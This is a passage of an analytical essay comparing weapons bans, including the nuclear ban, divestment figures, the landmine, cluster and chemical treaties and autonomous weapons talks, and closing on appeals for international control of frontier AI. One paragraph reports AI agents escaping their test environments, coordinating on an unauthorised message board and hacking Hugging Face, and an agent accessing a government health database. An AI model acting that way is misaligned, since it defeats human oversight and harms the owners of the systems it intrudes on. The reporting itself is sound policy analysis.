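The wording of the question also matters. Respondents in Japan first read about the treaty's objectives and how many countries had helped negotiate it, which may have made joining sound normal. A poll the same year by the research institute of the public broadcaster NHK found 65.9 per cent in favour of taking part, nine points lower. In Germany, a majority favoured signing in 2018, but a majority favoured keeping the bombs in 2022, which a member of the treaty cannot do. The different questions may partly explain these results. The security message in the Japanese survey came closest to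 stating such a drawback of joining, and support hardly changed, so the Japanese majority is more convincing than the European ones.

### Counting the investors

The main record of investment in nuclear weapons companies is *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports by PAX and ICAN. The latest report, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), identifies 25 companies that do nuclear weapons work for China, France, India, the United Kingdom or the United States. The researchers searched company filings and financial databases for institutions that own at least 0.5 per cent of a company's shares or bonds. They also included every bank they found that had lent to these companies, or helped them sell new shares or bonds, since January 2023, as well as some older loans that were still running.

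The threshold keeps the list manageable. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, it would have contained nearly 3,000 institutions, most with tiny holdings, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Who invests?* The actual list has 301, up from 260 in the previous edition.

| Edition's data year | Shares and bonds held ($bn) | Loans and underwriting ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 461 | 286 |
| 2023 | 477 | 276 |
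| 2024 | 514 | 270 |
| 2025 | 709 | 300 |

These totals include an investor's whole stake in each company, not just money for nuclear weapons. Boeing and Airbus also sell airliners, and Honeywell also makes thermostats. Muñoz and Snyder acknowledge this, and argue that money given to one part of a company frees money for the rest.

The $195 billion rise in holdings is also a poor measure of how much more investors chose to put into these companies, because a holding grows when the share price rises, even if nobody buys anything, and many defence shares rose steeply in 2025. Vanguard and BlackRock, the two biggest investors, mostly run funds that copy a market index, so they hold these companies more or less automatically. The list of companies changed too, with two additions and one removal. New lending and underwriting are a better guide to what financiers chose to do. They grew by 11 per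 cent, with nearly all of the growth in underwriting.

In February 2025, Salisbury CND's *At Great Cost*, a repost of ICAN's announcement, reported that the number of investors had fallen 23 per cent since the treaty took effect, and concluded that the ban was making financial institutions reconsider. A 23 per cent fall to 260 implies a starting figure of about 338, so the latest count of 301 reverses more than half of the fall. If the treaty is credited with the fall, the rise should count against it. Probably, though, neither change is much evidence of the treaty's effect, because mergers, share purchases and the choice of companies can all move an institution above or below the threshold. Statewatch's *Don't Bank on the Bomb* records that the 2013 edition listed 298 institutions, almost the same as the latest count, though the methods have changed since.

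### Who refuses to invest, and why

The series also tracks institutions that refuse to invest in nuclear weapons producers. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023) lists 109 with a public policy against it, up from 35 in 2014, 63 in 2018 and 77 in 2019. To qualify for the top category, a policy must exclude every producer of nuclear weapons and apply to all the institution's financial products, and the researchers check that the institution has no such investments left. Fifty-five institutions qualified, while the other 54 had policies with loopholes. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* describes common ones, such as exempting companies that earn only a small share of their revenue from nuclear weapons, or exempting funds that track an index. The second exemption can be very large because so much of the money is in index funds.

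The growth in exclusions is the best financial evidence for the stigma account, because the number passed 100 after the treaty took effect. But it had more than doubled before then, and campaigners had been pressing banks for years. To separate the treaty's influence from the campaign's, researchers would need to know how many institutions cite the treaty as their reason and when they adopted their policies. The published totals do not include this information, and ICAN refers only to "some investors" that use the legal norm against nuclear weapons as a guide.

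Muñoz and Snyder report that several institutions also cite the older treaty, the NPT, for the opposite purpose, to justify investing in the makers of NATO's nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises the United States, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. These institutions thus decide which weapons makers are acceptable by using the distinction that the ban treaty's supporters wanted to abolish.

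Even a genuine exclusion may cost a weapons maker very little. When a pension fund sells its shares in Northrop Grumman, another investor buys them and the company itself loses no money. If enough investors refused to hold the shares, the price would fall and raising new capital would cost the company more. If investors with a tenth of the market's money refused, the others would have to hold about 11 per cent more of the company than before, and might want a slightly higher return for doing so. Banks could have a more direct effect by refusing to lend, but only if other banks did not take their place. Governments also pay for nuclear weapons through long contracts, and could cover higher borrowing costs if they wanted the weapons enough. Lists of investors and policies don't show whether divestment hurts these companies. To find out, researchers would have to compare the companies' borrowing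 costs with those of similar companies that do no nuclear work.

Divestment also reaches some countries much more easily than others. The state owns or controls Russia's nuclear weapons makers, and the researchers found either no outside investors or too little public information to identify the companies. None of the 25 companies is Pakistani, Israeli or North Korean either, and information about China's is scarce. Campaigners can embarrass a Danish pension fund, but they have no comparable way to press the Russian state company that makes Iskander missiles. Pressure on investors, at least, therefore falls mainly on open societies, as the harm account predicts.

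### Europe loosens its rules

Since 2024 several European investors have relaxed their policies on nuclear weapons makers. Danske Bank opened its funds to more of these companies, and the German insurer Allianz admitted them to funds sold as socially responsible. The Swedish bank SEB now accepts those with headquarters in NATO countries. The Danish pension fund PFA and the Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar no longer exclude nuclear weapons completely. PFA gave rising global tensions as its reason. Many other institutions have kept their exclusions, according to Muñoz and Snyder.

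The European Commission moved in the same direction in December 2025. Its rules on sustainable finance had used the term "controversial weapons", which many European investors took to include nuclear ones. A new notice replaced it with "prohibited weapons" and limited that term to anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. Muñoz and Snyder report that the notice explicitly leaves out nuclear weapons, although twelve European financial institutions had asked earlier that year for a wider definition. Investors may still exclude nuclear weapons. Most EU members have joined the treaties banning the four listed categories, but only Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the nuclear ban. The Commission's choice follows from that, and it shows that the ban has little legal weight in European finance while most governments there stay out.

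A survey by the investment bank Jefferies suggests that fund managers are almost evenly split on nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost ‘Nuclear Exposure’* (2026) reports that 34 per cent allow investment in nuclear weaponry and 38 per cent prohibit it. Those that allow some exposure often set limits based on alliances or treaties. A stigma survives, since few ordinary industries would be excluded by so many managers, but Jefferies also found that many managers had become more open to defence investments in recent years.

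Norway may be the most important test. Its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns shares in more than 7,000 companies and has had ethical guidelines since 2004. It long refused to invest in nuclear weapons makers, and as recently as 2024 it excluded General Dynamics and L3Harris on those grounds. Muñoz and Snyder still list the fund as an investor, with $6.1 billion, probably because it defines a nuclear weapons maker more narrowly than they do. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the guidelines for a review. Under the Norwegian government's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global*, making nuclear weapons is grounds for considering "ownership activities", meaning the use of the fund's influence as a shareholder.

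The committee that carried out the review reported in October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from NHH, the university of one committee member, explains that the fund would still generally avoid nuclear weapons makers, except those based in countries that are both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and allies of Norway. Those countries are the United States, Britain and France.

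Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, had asked for the review. He called it "a paradox" that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund cannot invest in the companies that make the deterrent credible, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). In a submission to the committee, ICAN (2026) had replied that a country can do business with a company without also seeking to profit from it. That is true, but if making these weapons is too wrong to invest in, relying on them for defence is hard to justify. The committee proposes to resolve this contradiction by dropping the investment ban, whereas supporters of the ban treaty want umbrella states to give up nuclear protection.

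According to ICAN, other investors model their own guidelines on the fund's, so the change would matter beyond Norway. But it may not happen, because Labour governs without a majority and the two parties it needs to pass its budget, the Greens and the Socialist Left, both attacked the proposal. So did the youth wing of Labour, which is Stoltenberg's own party. Only the right-wing Progress Party clearly welcomed it. The government has yet to take a position, and parliament is due to vote in June 2027.

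## Other weapons bans made without the main holders

The European Commission's new list of prohibited weapons includes anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, although the United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban. Smaller states and campaigners moved negotiations on both treaties out of the usual forums so they could finish them, and the nuclear ban's supporters followed their example. The behavior of non-members since then is the closest thing to direct evidence of how such a ban can affect governments that reject it.

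### Landmines

The mine ban also began after talks run by consensus failed to produce a ban. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs, could agree only on limits for anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted it, Norway hosted the final talks in September 1997, and more than 120 states signed in December. The United States joined the talks but did not sign, because the other states refused the exceptions it asked for, including one for Korea. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either.

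These outsiders had the largest stockpiles, but many other producers joined. Italy had been one of the world's biggest exporters of mines, and Britain, France, Germany and Belgium had also made them. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. By December 2025, 166 states were bound by it and 31 were outside it, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey.

Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines. The destruction figure mostly reflects how well members kept their promises. The end of transfers is better evidence of the treaty's effect on states outside it, because a manufacturer loses most of its customers when more than 160 states may not buy its product, whatever its own government has signed. More than fifty countries once made these mines, and only about a dozen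 still do or reserve the right to. But the treaty did not cause all of this change. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991.

Wars have since weakened this restraint. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army uses them too. In November 2024 the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which as a party to the treaty may not accept them. Human Rights Watch (2025) shows campaigners protesting against this at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia. Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania’s departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers* carries a notice that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. Mines laid decades ago still cause casualties, so the total is only a rough guide to what governments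 are doing now.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and kill people years later, as mines do. In November 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks three months later. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty that took effect in August 2010. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed away. Britain, which had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, attended and, during the conference, agreed to give them up.

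Negotiators made it easy for America's allies to join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Article 21 lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, and most of NATO joined. The nuclear ban has no such clause because its supporters rejected nuclear deterrence.

The United States later sought a weaker agreement in the CCW that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states refused in November 2011, fearing that it would make newer ones seem acceptable. The CCW's consensus rule let them block the agreement, so in this case the rule protected the ban.

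Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any state after it joined the treaty. States outside the treaty have been less consistent. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 and blamed a political climate in which export approvals were hard to obtain. This is good evidence of stigma in a country that never signed, though reports that Saudi Arabia had used American cluster bombs in Yemen had also made those exports controversial.

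But the effect did not last. The United States began sending cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in July 2023. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them (The National, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026), but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions.

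Human Rights Watch (2026) lists five countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions that used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. It also found evidence of production in nine countries, including China, India, South Korea, Poland and Romania. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. The treaty has 112 parties, but new members are joining more slowly, as a working paper for its 2026 review acknowledges (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Only Vanuatu has joined since 2023.

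### Leaving under threat

Until 2025 no state had left either treaty. Both allow a party to withdraw after six months' notice.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
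| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Jurist's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries formally condemned Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty. Less than four months later, Lithuania gave notice that it was leaving the mine ban as well. A press release from Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) argues that the first exit had already damaged the mine ban and warns of a "wider domino effect". That may be partly right, but Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster munitions treaty and, like Lithuania, they feared Russia, so they might well have left the mine ban without Lithuania's example.

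The five states that left were only 3 per cent of the mine ban's members, but they were five of the seven that Russia could invade across a land border, leaving aside its ally Belarus. Of the other two, Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and Norway stayed a full member. The treaty had made a practical difference, since Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines to comply.

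Ukraine could not legally leave the landmine treaty, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. The nuclear ban has a similar clause. Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* quotes the International Campaign to Ban Landmines as saying that the landmine treaty does not permit suspension either. Ukraine suspended it anyway, and other members had no means of stopping it. Sceptics would expect any weapons ban to fail this way once a government thinks its survival is at stake. But about 160 states that faced no invasion kept to the treaty, including Norway, which has Russian troops across its border.

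### Chemical weapons, with the holders inside

The United States and Russia, which together had more than nine-tenths of the chemical weapons that states later declared, helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention. Diplomats negotiated it for more than a decade in the Conference on Disarmament, where every member had a veto. They finished in 1992, and the treaty took effect in April 1997. The two countries had agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Nerve gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and both countries kept nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack.

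The treaty also created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors watched governments destroy about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. They also visit civilian chemical plants, and any member can request a short-notice inspection of another. Members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, so a country with a chemical industry loses trade by staying out. All but a handful of states now belong, 193 in total.

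Syria was one of the few states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia offered a deal, and within weeks Syria had joined the treaty and admitted inspectors, who oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. No outsider in the other cases here accepted a ban so quickly. Syria did so under a military threat from one great power and pressure from another, both of them members of the treaty.

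Even so, Syria hid part of its programme. Inspectors later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed investigation into who was responsible. Verification made cheating harder to deny, but punishment still depended on the Security Council.

### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments in the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. According to activists quoted in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a few drones have already struck targets independently, but armies have not deployed such weapons widely. A ban would therefore be largely preventive. The CCW's members set a precedent in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in large numbers. The United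 States agreed to that ban and gave up little by doing so.

Austria, which drafted the mine ban and hosted the Vienna conference on nuclear weapons, has led the effort on autonomous weapons at the UN, where its resolutions have passed easily.

| Vote | Yes–no–abstained | Voted no |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
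| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United Nations record of the first vote and Human Rights Watch's list for 2024 show how positions have changed. China has abstained every time. India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and the United Nations' summary for 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, lists it among neither the opponents nor the abstainers. The three Baltic states and Ukraine abstained in 2024 but not in 2025. The United States switched from yes to no. Support has held up since, with 163 states in favour in a more recent vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

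Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States reversed its vote on military AI in general, as well as on weapons that choose their own targets. It opposed a resolution to continue discussing military AI, objecting that this could lead to a system of global governance. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. These three already accepted much of the substance, so at least part of their objection must have been to the wording or to other states setting the rule.

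Voting for these resolutions commits a state to very little. The 2025 text asks the CCW to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Fewer governments support a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating it during the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Support for a nuclear prohibition also shrank as the commitments became firmer.

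In early September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the review conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. Belgium joined the proposal even though it hosts American nuclear bombs and stayed away from the nuclear ban talks in 2017. Evidently its alliance leaves it freer to lead on autonomous weapons than on nuclear ones.

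The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could have blocked a mandate. It instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

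Switzerland can point out that the United States and Russia are still taking part in the talks and have agreed to work on a text. But both will still have a veto in 2028, and they can continue developing the weapons until then. The majority could take the negotiations outside the CCW, as the supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans did within months of failing there. Three days after the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had wanted them to begin by the end of 2026.

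Leaving would make agreement easier, but it would not make compliance easier to check. A software update can turn a pilot-controlled drone into one that chooses its own targets within hours, and the drone would look the same to an inspector. Armies also have a strong reason to want autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

### The cases side by side

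| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Chemical weapons | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value to holders | Modest, but high for a state expecting invasion | Considerable against spread-out troops | Low against protected troops | Growing, but still uncertain | Very high, in the holders' judgement |
| Substitutes | Other barriers, anti-vehicle mines, drones | Precision rockets and single large warheads | Conventional arms, with nuclear ones as a deterrent | Remotely piloted systems, which jamming can stop | None that threatens a rival's survival as reliably |
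| Verification | Members' own reports | Members' own reports | Permanent inspectorate | None agreed, and software is hard to inspect | Required by the treaty but not yet designed |
| Main holders in the talks | United States attended but did not sign, and several European producers joined | United States, Russia and China absent, but Britain, France and Germany joined | United States and Russia helped write the treaty | Present, with a veto | All absent |
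| Alliance dependence | Slight | Real, but Article 21 allows joint operations | Slight | Slight so far | Strong, with 33 umbrella states |
| Effect on non-parties | Trade nearly ended and production fell, but use has revived in wars | Some restraint, now fading | Strong pressure to join, and few remain outside | No treaty yet | No visible effect on arsenals |

States without a weapon have influenced its holders most where the weapon was easy to replace. The mine ban changed US practice for about two decades, though the United States never signed it. For chemical weapons, the holders themselves wanted the ban, and inspections and trade rules then led most of the rest to join. None of the five cases combines a weapon its holders consider vital, a ban written without them, and a large effect on their behaviour.

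Unlike the nuclear ban, the mine and cluster munition bans let America's allies join and keep their alliance almost unchanged, so those treaties could gain rich, well-armed members that mattered to Washington. The 2025 votes in the General Assembly reflect this difference. That year's resolution on the mine ban passed with 159 votes in favour, 19 abstentions and only Russia against, so many governments that stay outside the ban evidently see no need to oppose it. The resolution on the nuclear ban drew 45 votes against.

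### How much five cases can prove

The table compares five weapons on six features. Even if each feature could only be high or low, there would be 64 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Several possible causes also occur together. Mines were cheap to replace, some of their producers joined the talks, and the Cold War had just ended. Any of these might explain the mine treaty's influence, and comparing these five weapons cannot separate their effects.

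The choice of cases makes bans look more successful than they are, because people remember the campaigns that produced treaties. In 1932 a world disarmament conference in Geneva discussed abolishing bomber aircraft, but no ban resulted. A fair sample would include such failures, along with campaigns too small for anyone to have recorded. Much of the evidence on mines and cluster munitions also comes from organisations that campaigned for the bans. They name users and producers country by country, which makes their claims easier to check, but they have an interest in crediting the treaties with any restraint they find.

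The comparison also depends on when it is made. In 2021 someone could have called the mine ban a nearly complete success, and the later withdrawals would have been hard to foresee. The nuclear ban has been in force for less than six years, and there has been a major war in Europe for most of that time. It might have done better in the 1990s, and the mine ban might have failed if Canada had proposed it in 2022.

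### Are nuclear weapons a category apart?

A defender of deterrence can accept everything in the table and still argue that it has little bearing on nuclear weapons. Armies gave up mines and nerve gas because they expected to win wars without them, but no number of tanks could protect a disarmed state from a rival that had secretly kept a few warheads. The chemical weapons ban, like the biological weapons ban that Perkovich discusses, may even have been possible only because the states holding those weapons had nuclear weapons in reserve. Nuclear-armed states have no more powerful weapon to fall back on, so they can't give up their warheads on the same terms.

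Supporters of the ban can reply that military value is partly a matter of opinion, and opinions change. American commanders long insisted that they needed mines. In 1996 fifteen retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Nuclear planners have changed their minds too. In 1991 the United States withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from Europe and its ships, after decades of calling them essential, and South Africa gave up its whole arsenal.

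The reply works against the claim that every existing warhead, or every bomb in an ally's bunker, is indispensable, but it is much weaker against the claim that a state with a nuclear-armed enemy needs some warheads. South Africa had no such enemy, and the United States kept thousands of other nuclear weapons when it withdrew the short-range ones. The withdrawals from the mine ban also show that military opinion can change back quickly. Finland took years to destroy its mines and later took a few months to decide that it wanted the option of using them again. A government that had given up nuclear weapons could regret it just as quickly, and would be in more danger.

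## What states without frontier AI have asked for since 2025

Since September 2025, campaigners, UN officials and governments without frontier AI companies have repeatedly appealed for international control of frontier AI. None of these appeals has led to treaty negotiations so far. They contain three demands: a say in setting the thresholds above which a model counts as too dangerous, access to the technology, and protection from harm by other countries' AI. A government can get one of these without the others. Good American and Chinese safety rules would protect Kenyans even if Kenya had no part in writing them, and an American company could sell Kenya a model whose risks no Kenyan official could check.

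### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Three research and advocacy groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

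According to the campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations had signed the call by its launch. The totals later passed 300 and 90. No government signed, and the presidents and prime ministers on the list had all left office. The signatories in *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also include some from the AI industry, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

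The organisers give examples of possible red lines. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it to score citizens on their behaviour. Others concern what AI systems do on their own, such as copying or improving themselves without human permission. But the campaign doesn't endorse any specific lines, because the organisers think definitions must come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

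Some of the difficulty is technical, because a red line is useful only if someone can test whether a system will cross it. Supporters of the campaign make this point in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They suggest marking what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area. A ban on self-replication might be fairly easy to define this way, because copying leaves identifiable traces. A ban on "power-seeking" would be much harder to define, because an AI system that asks for more computing power to finish a user's task is gaining resources, but few people would want to forbid that.

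Developers would then have to show in advance that their systems will not cross the line. For many current systems built on large language models, the article says that "probably they cannot". It proposes requiring this anyway, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. The position is consistent, but a strict red line could then rule out models that companies already sell, which a government would want to know before signing.

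Leaving the red lines unspecified probably also helped collect signatures. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful models, signed the same text as the chief scientist of a company that develops them. They might not have agreed on a list of specific lines. But this makes the signatures weak evidence of which limits anyone would accept.

The organisers see signs of agreement in the six workshops they held in the campaign's first six months, some with officials from Brazil, India, Japan, Britain and the EU. The same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. But people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and agreeing on which subjects need limits is much easier than agreeing on what those limits should be.

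Companies currently set most of the thresholds for frontier models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for doing so. The campaign wants governments to harmonise and strengthen these definitions, which would move the decision from company boards to an international agreement.

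The campaign's organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers would issue a statement launching them. Either step would only have started talks, whereas the Call is for a finished agreement by that deadline. In early December 2026 neither step appeared close, and on 23 November the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments to produce a framework within the following year. The campaign's website lists the American vice president, JD Vance, among leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what his government has told the UN.

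### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Serving leaders made their own appeal a year later, on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish presidency published it with a list of signatories.

The list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a higher number. The Finnish president's office counts 20 in its announcement, *Presidentti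 Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

The United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing, according to Stanciuc, but their absence is weak evidence of opposition. France chaired a Security Council meeting on the subject two days later, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability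 thresholds.

The first request is for outside experts to test models before release, with enough access to do so properly. They might, for instance, try to get a model to help design a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The leaders address this request to companies, which can promise to test their models, but only a government can make testing mandatory. For most frontier models, that would mean the United States or China, or a market big enough to make testing a condition of sale.

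The institution is the most ambitious of the three ideas. Suppose it existed and had set a threshold at the point where a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. If evaluators found that a new model had reached that threshold, the institution would call governments together, including those of countries like Iceland and Kenya that have no frontier company. These countries would gain some standing, because they would learn of the danger and could question the developer's government about it.

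The call leaves open who would set the thresholds and what governments could do once they had met. A red line forbids something, but crossing one of these thresholds would only lead to a meeting, and the company might still release the model. A news agency summary in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, describes an institution that would summon states that cross the limits. That would be a stronger power than the one in the English text, where it is models that cross the thresholds and nobody is put on trial.

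An NRK presenter asked Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal could change. He called the question reasonable, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic means it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier and the consequences were global. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or hold back, and that he preferred to cooperate. Støre, who like Stubb did not ask for a halt, wanted the most advanced models to develop only as fast as people could keep them under control.

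### Støre's earlier campaign

Støre had launched a similar effort before. In spring 2012, as Norway's foreign minister, he announced a conference on nuclear weapons. He left that post in September, and his successor, Espen Barth Eide, opened the conference in Oslo in March 2013. Støre has been prime minister since 2021, and his government observed the first meeting of the ban treaty's members but later stopped attending.

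This connection is easy to overstate. The Norwegian and Finnish announcements of the AI call do not mention the Oslo conference, and Støre's involvement in both does not show that he modelled one on the other. Norway often hosts and sponsors diplomacy of this kind, including the talks that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The supporters also differ. Twelve of the 20 countries behind the AI call are umbrella states, and only the Netherlands among them took part in negotiating the nuclear ban.

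### The Security Council hears from the companies

France held the presidency of the Security Council that September and used it to call a meeting of ministers on frontier AI on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. AI also came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

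Recent incidents had made the risks less hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has no frontier AI company, so this was a small case of an AI system intruding on a state that had no part in building it. Albanese had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call two days earlier.

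Four outside speakers addressed the Council: the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify compliance.

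Amodei's proposal is closer to a red line than anything in the Norwegian and Finnish call. Altman went furthest on who should decide. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Non-developer states can quote this back to OpenAI, much as states without nuclear weapons quoted the nuclear-weapon states' words about humanitarian consequences. But Altman was speaking for a company, and the American government took a different view at the same meeting.

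### The American and Chinese replies

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting. A year earlier, he told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He was less blunt in the later statement, where he accepted that governments may discuss AI at the UN.

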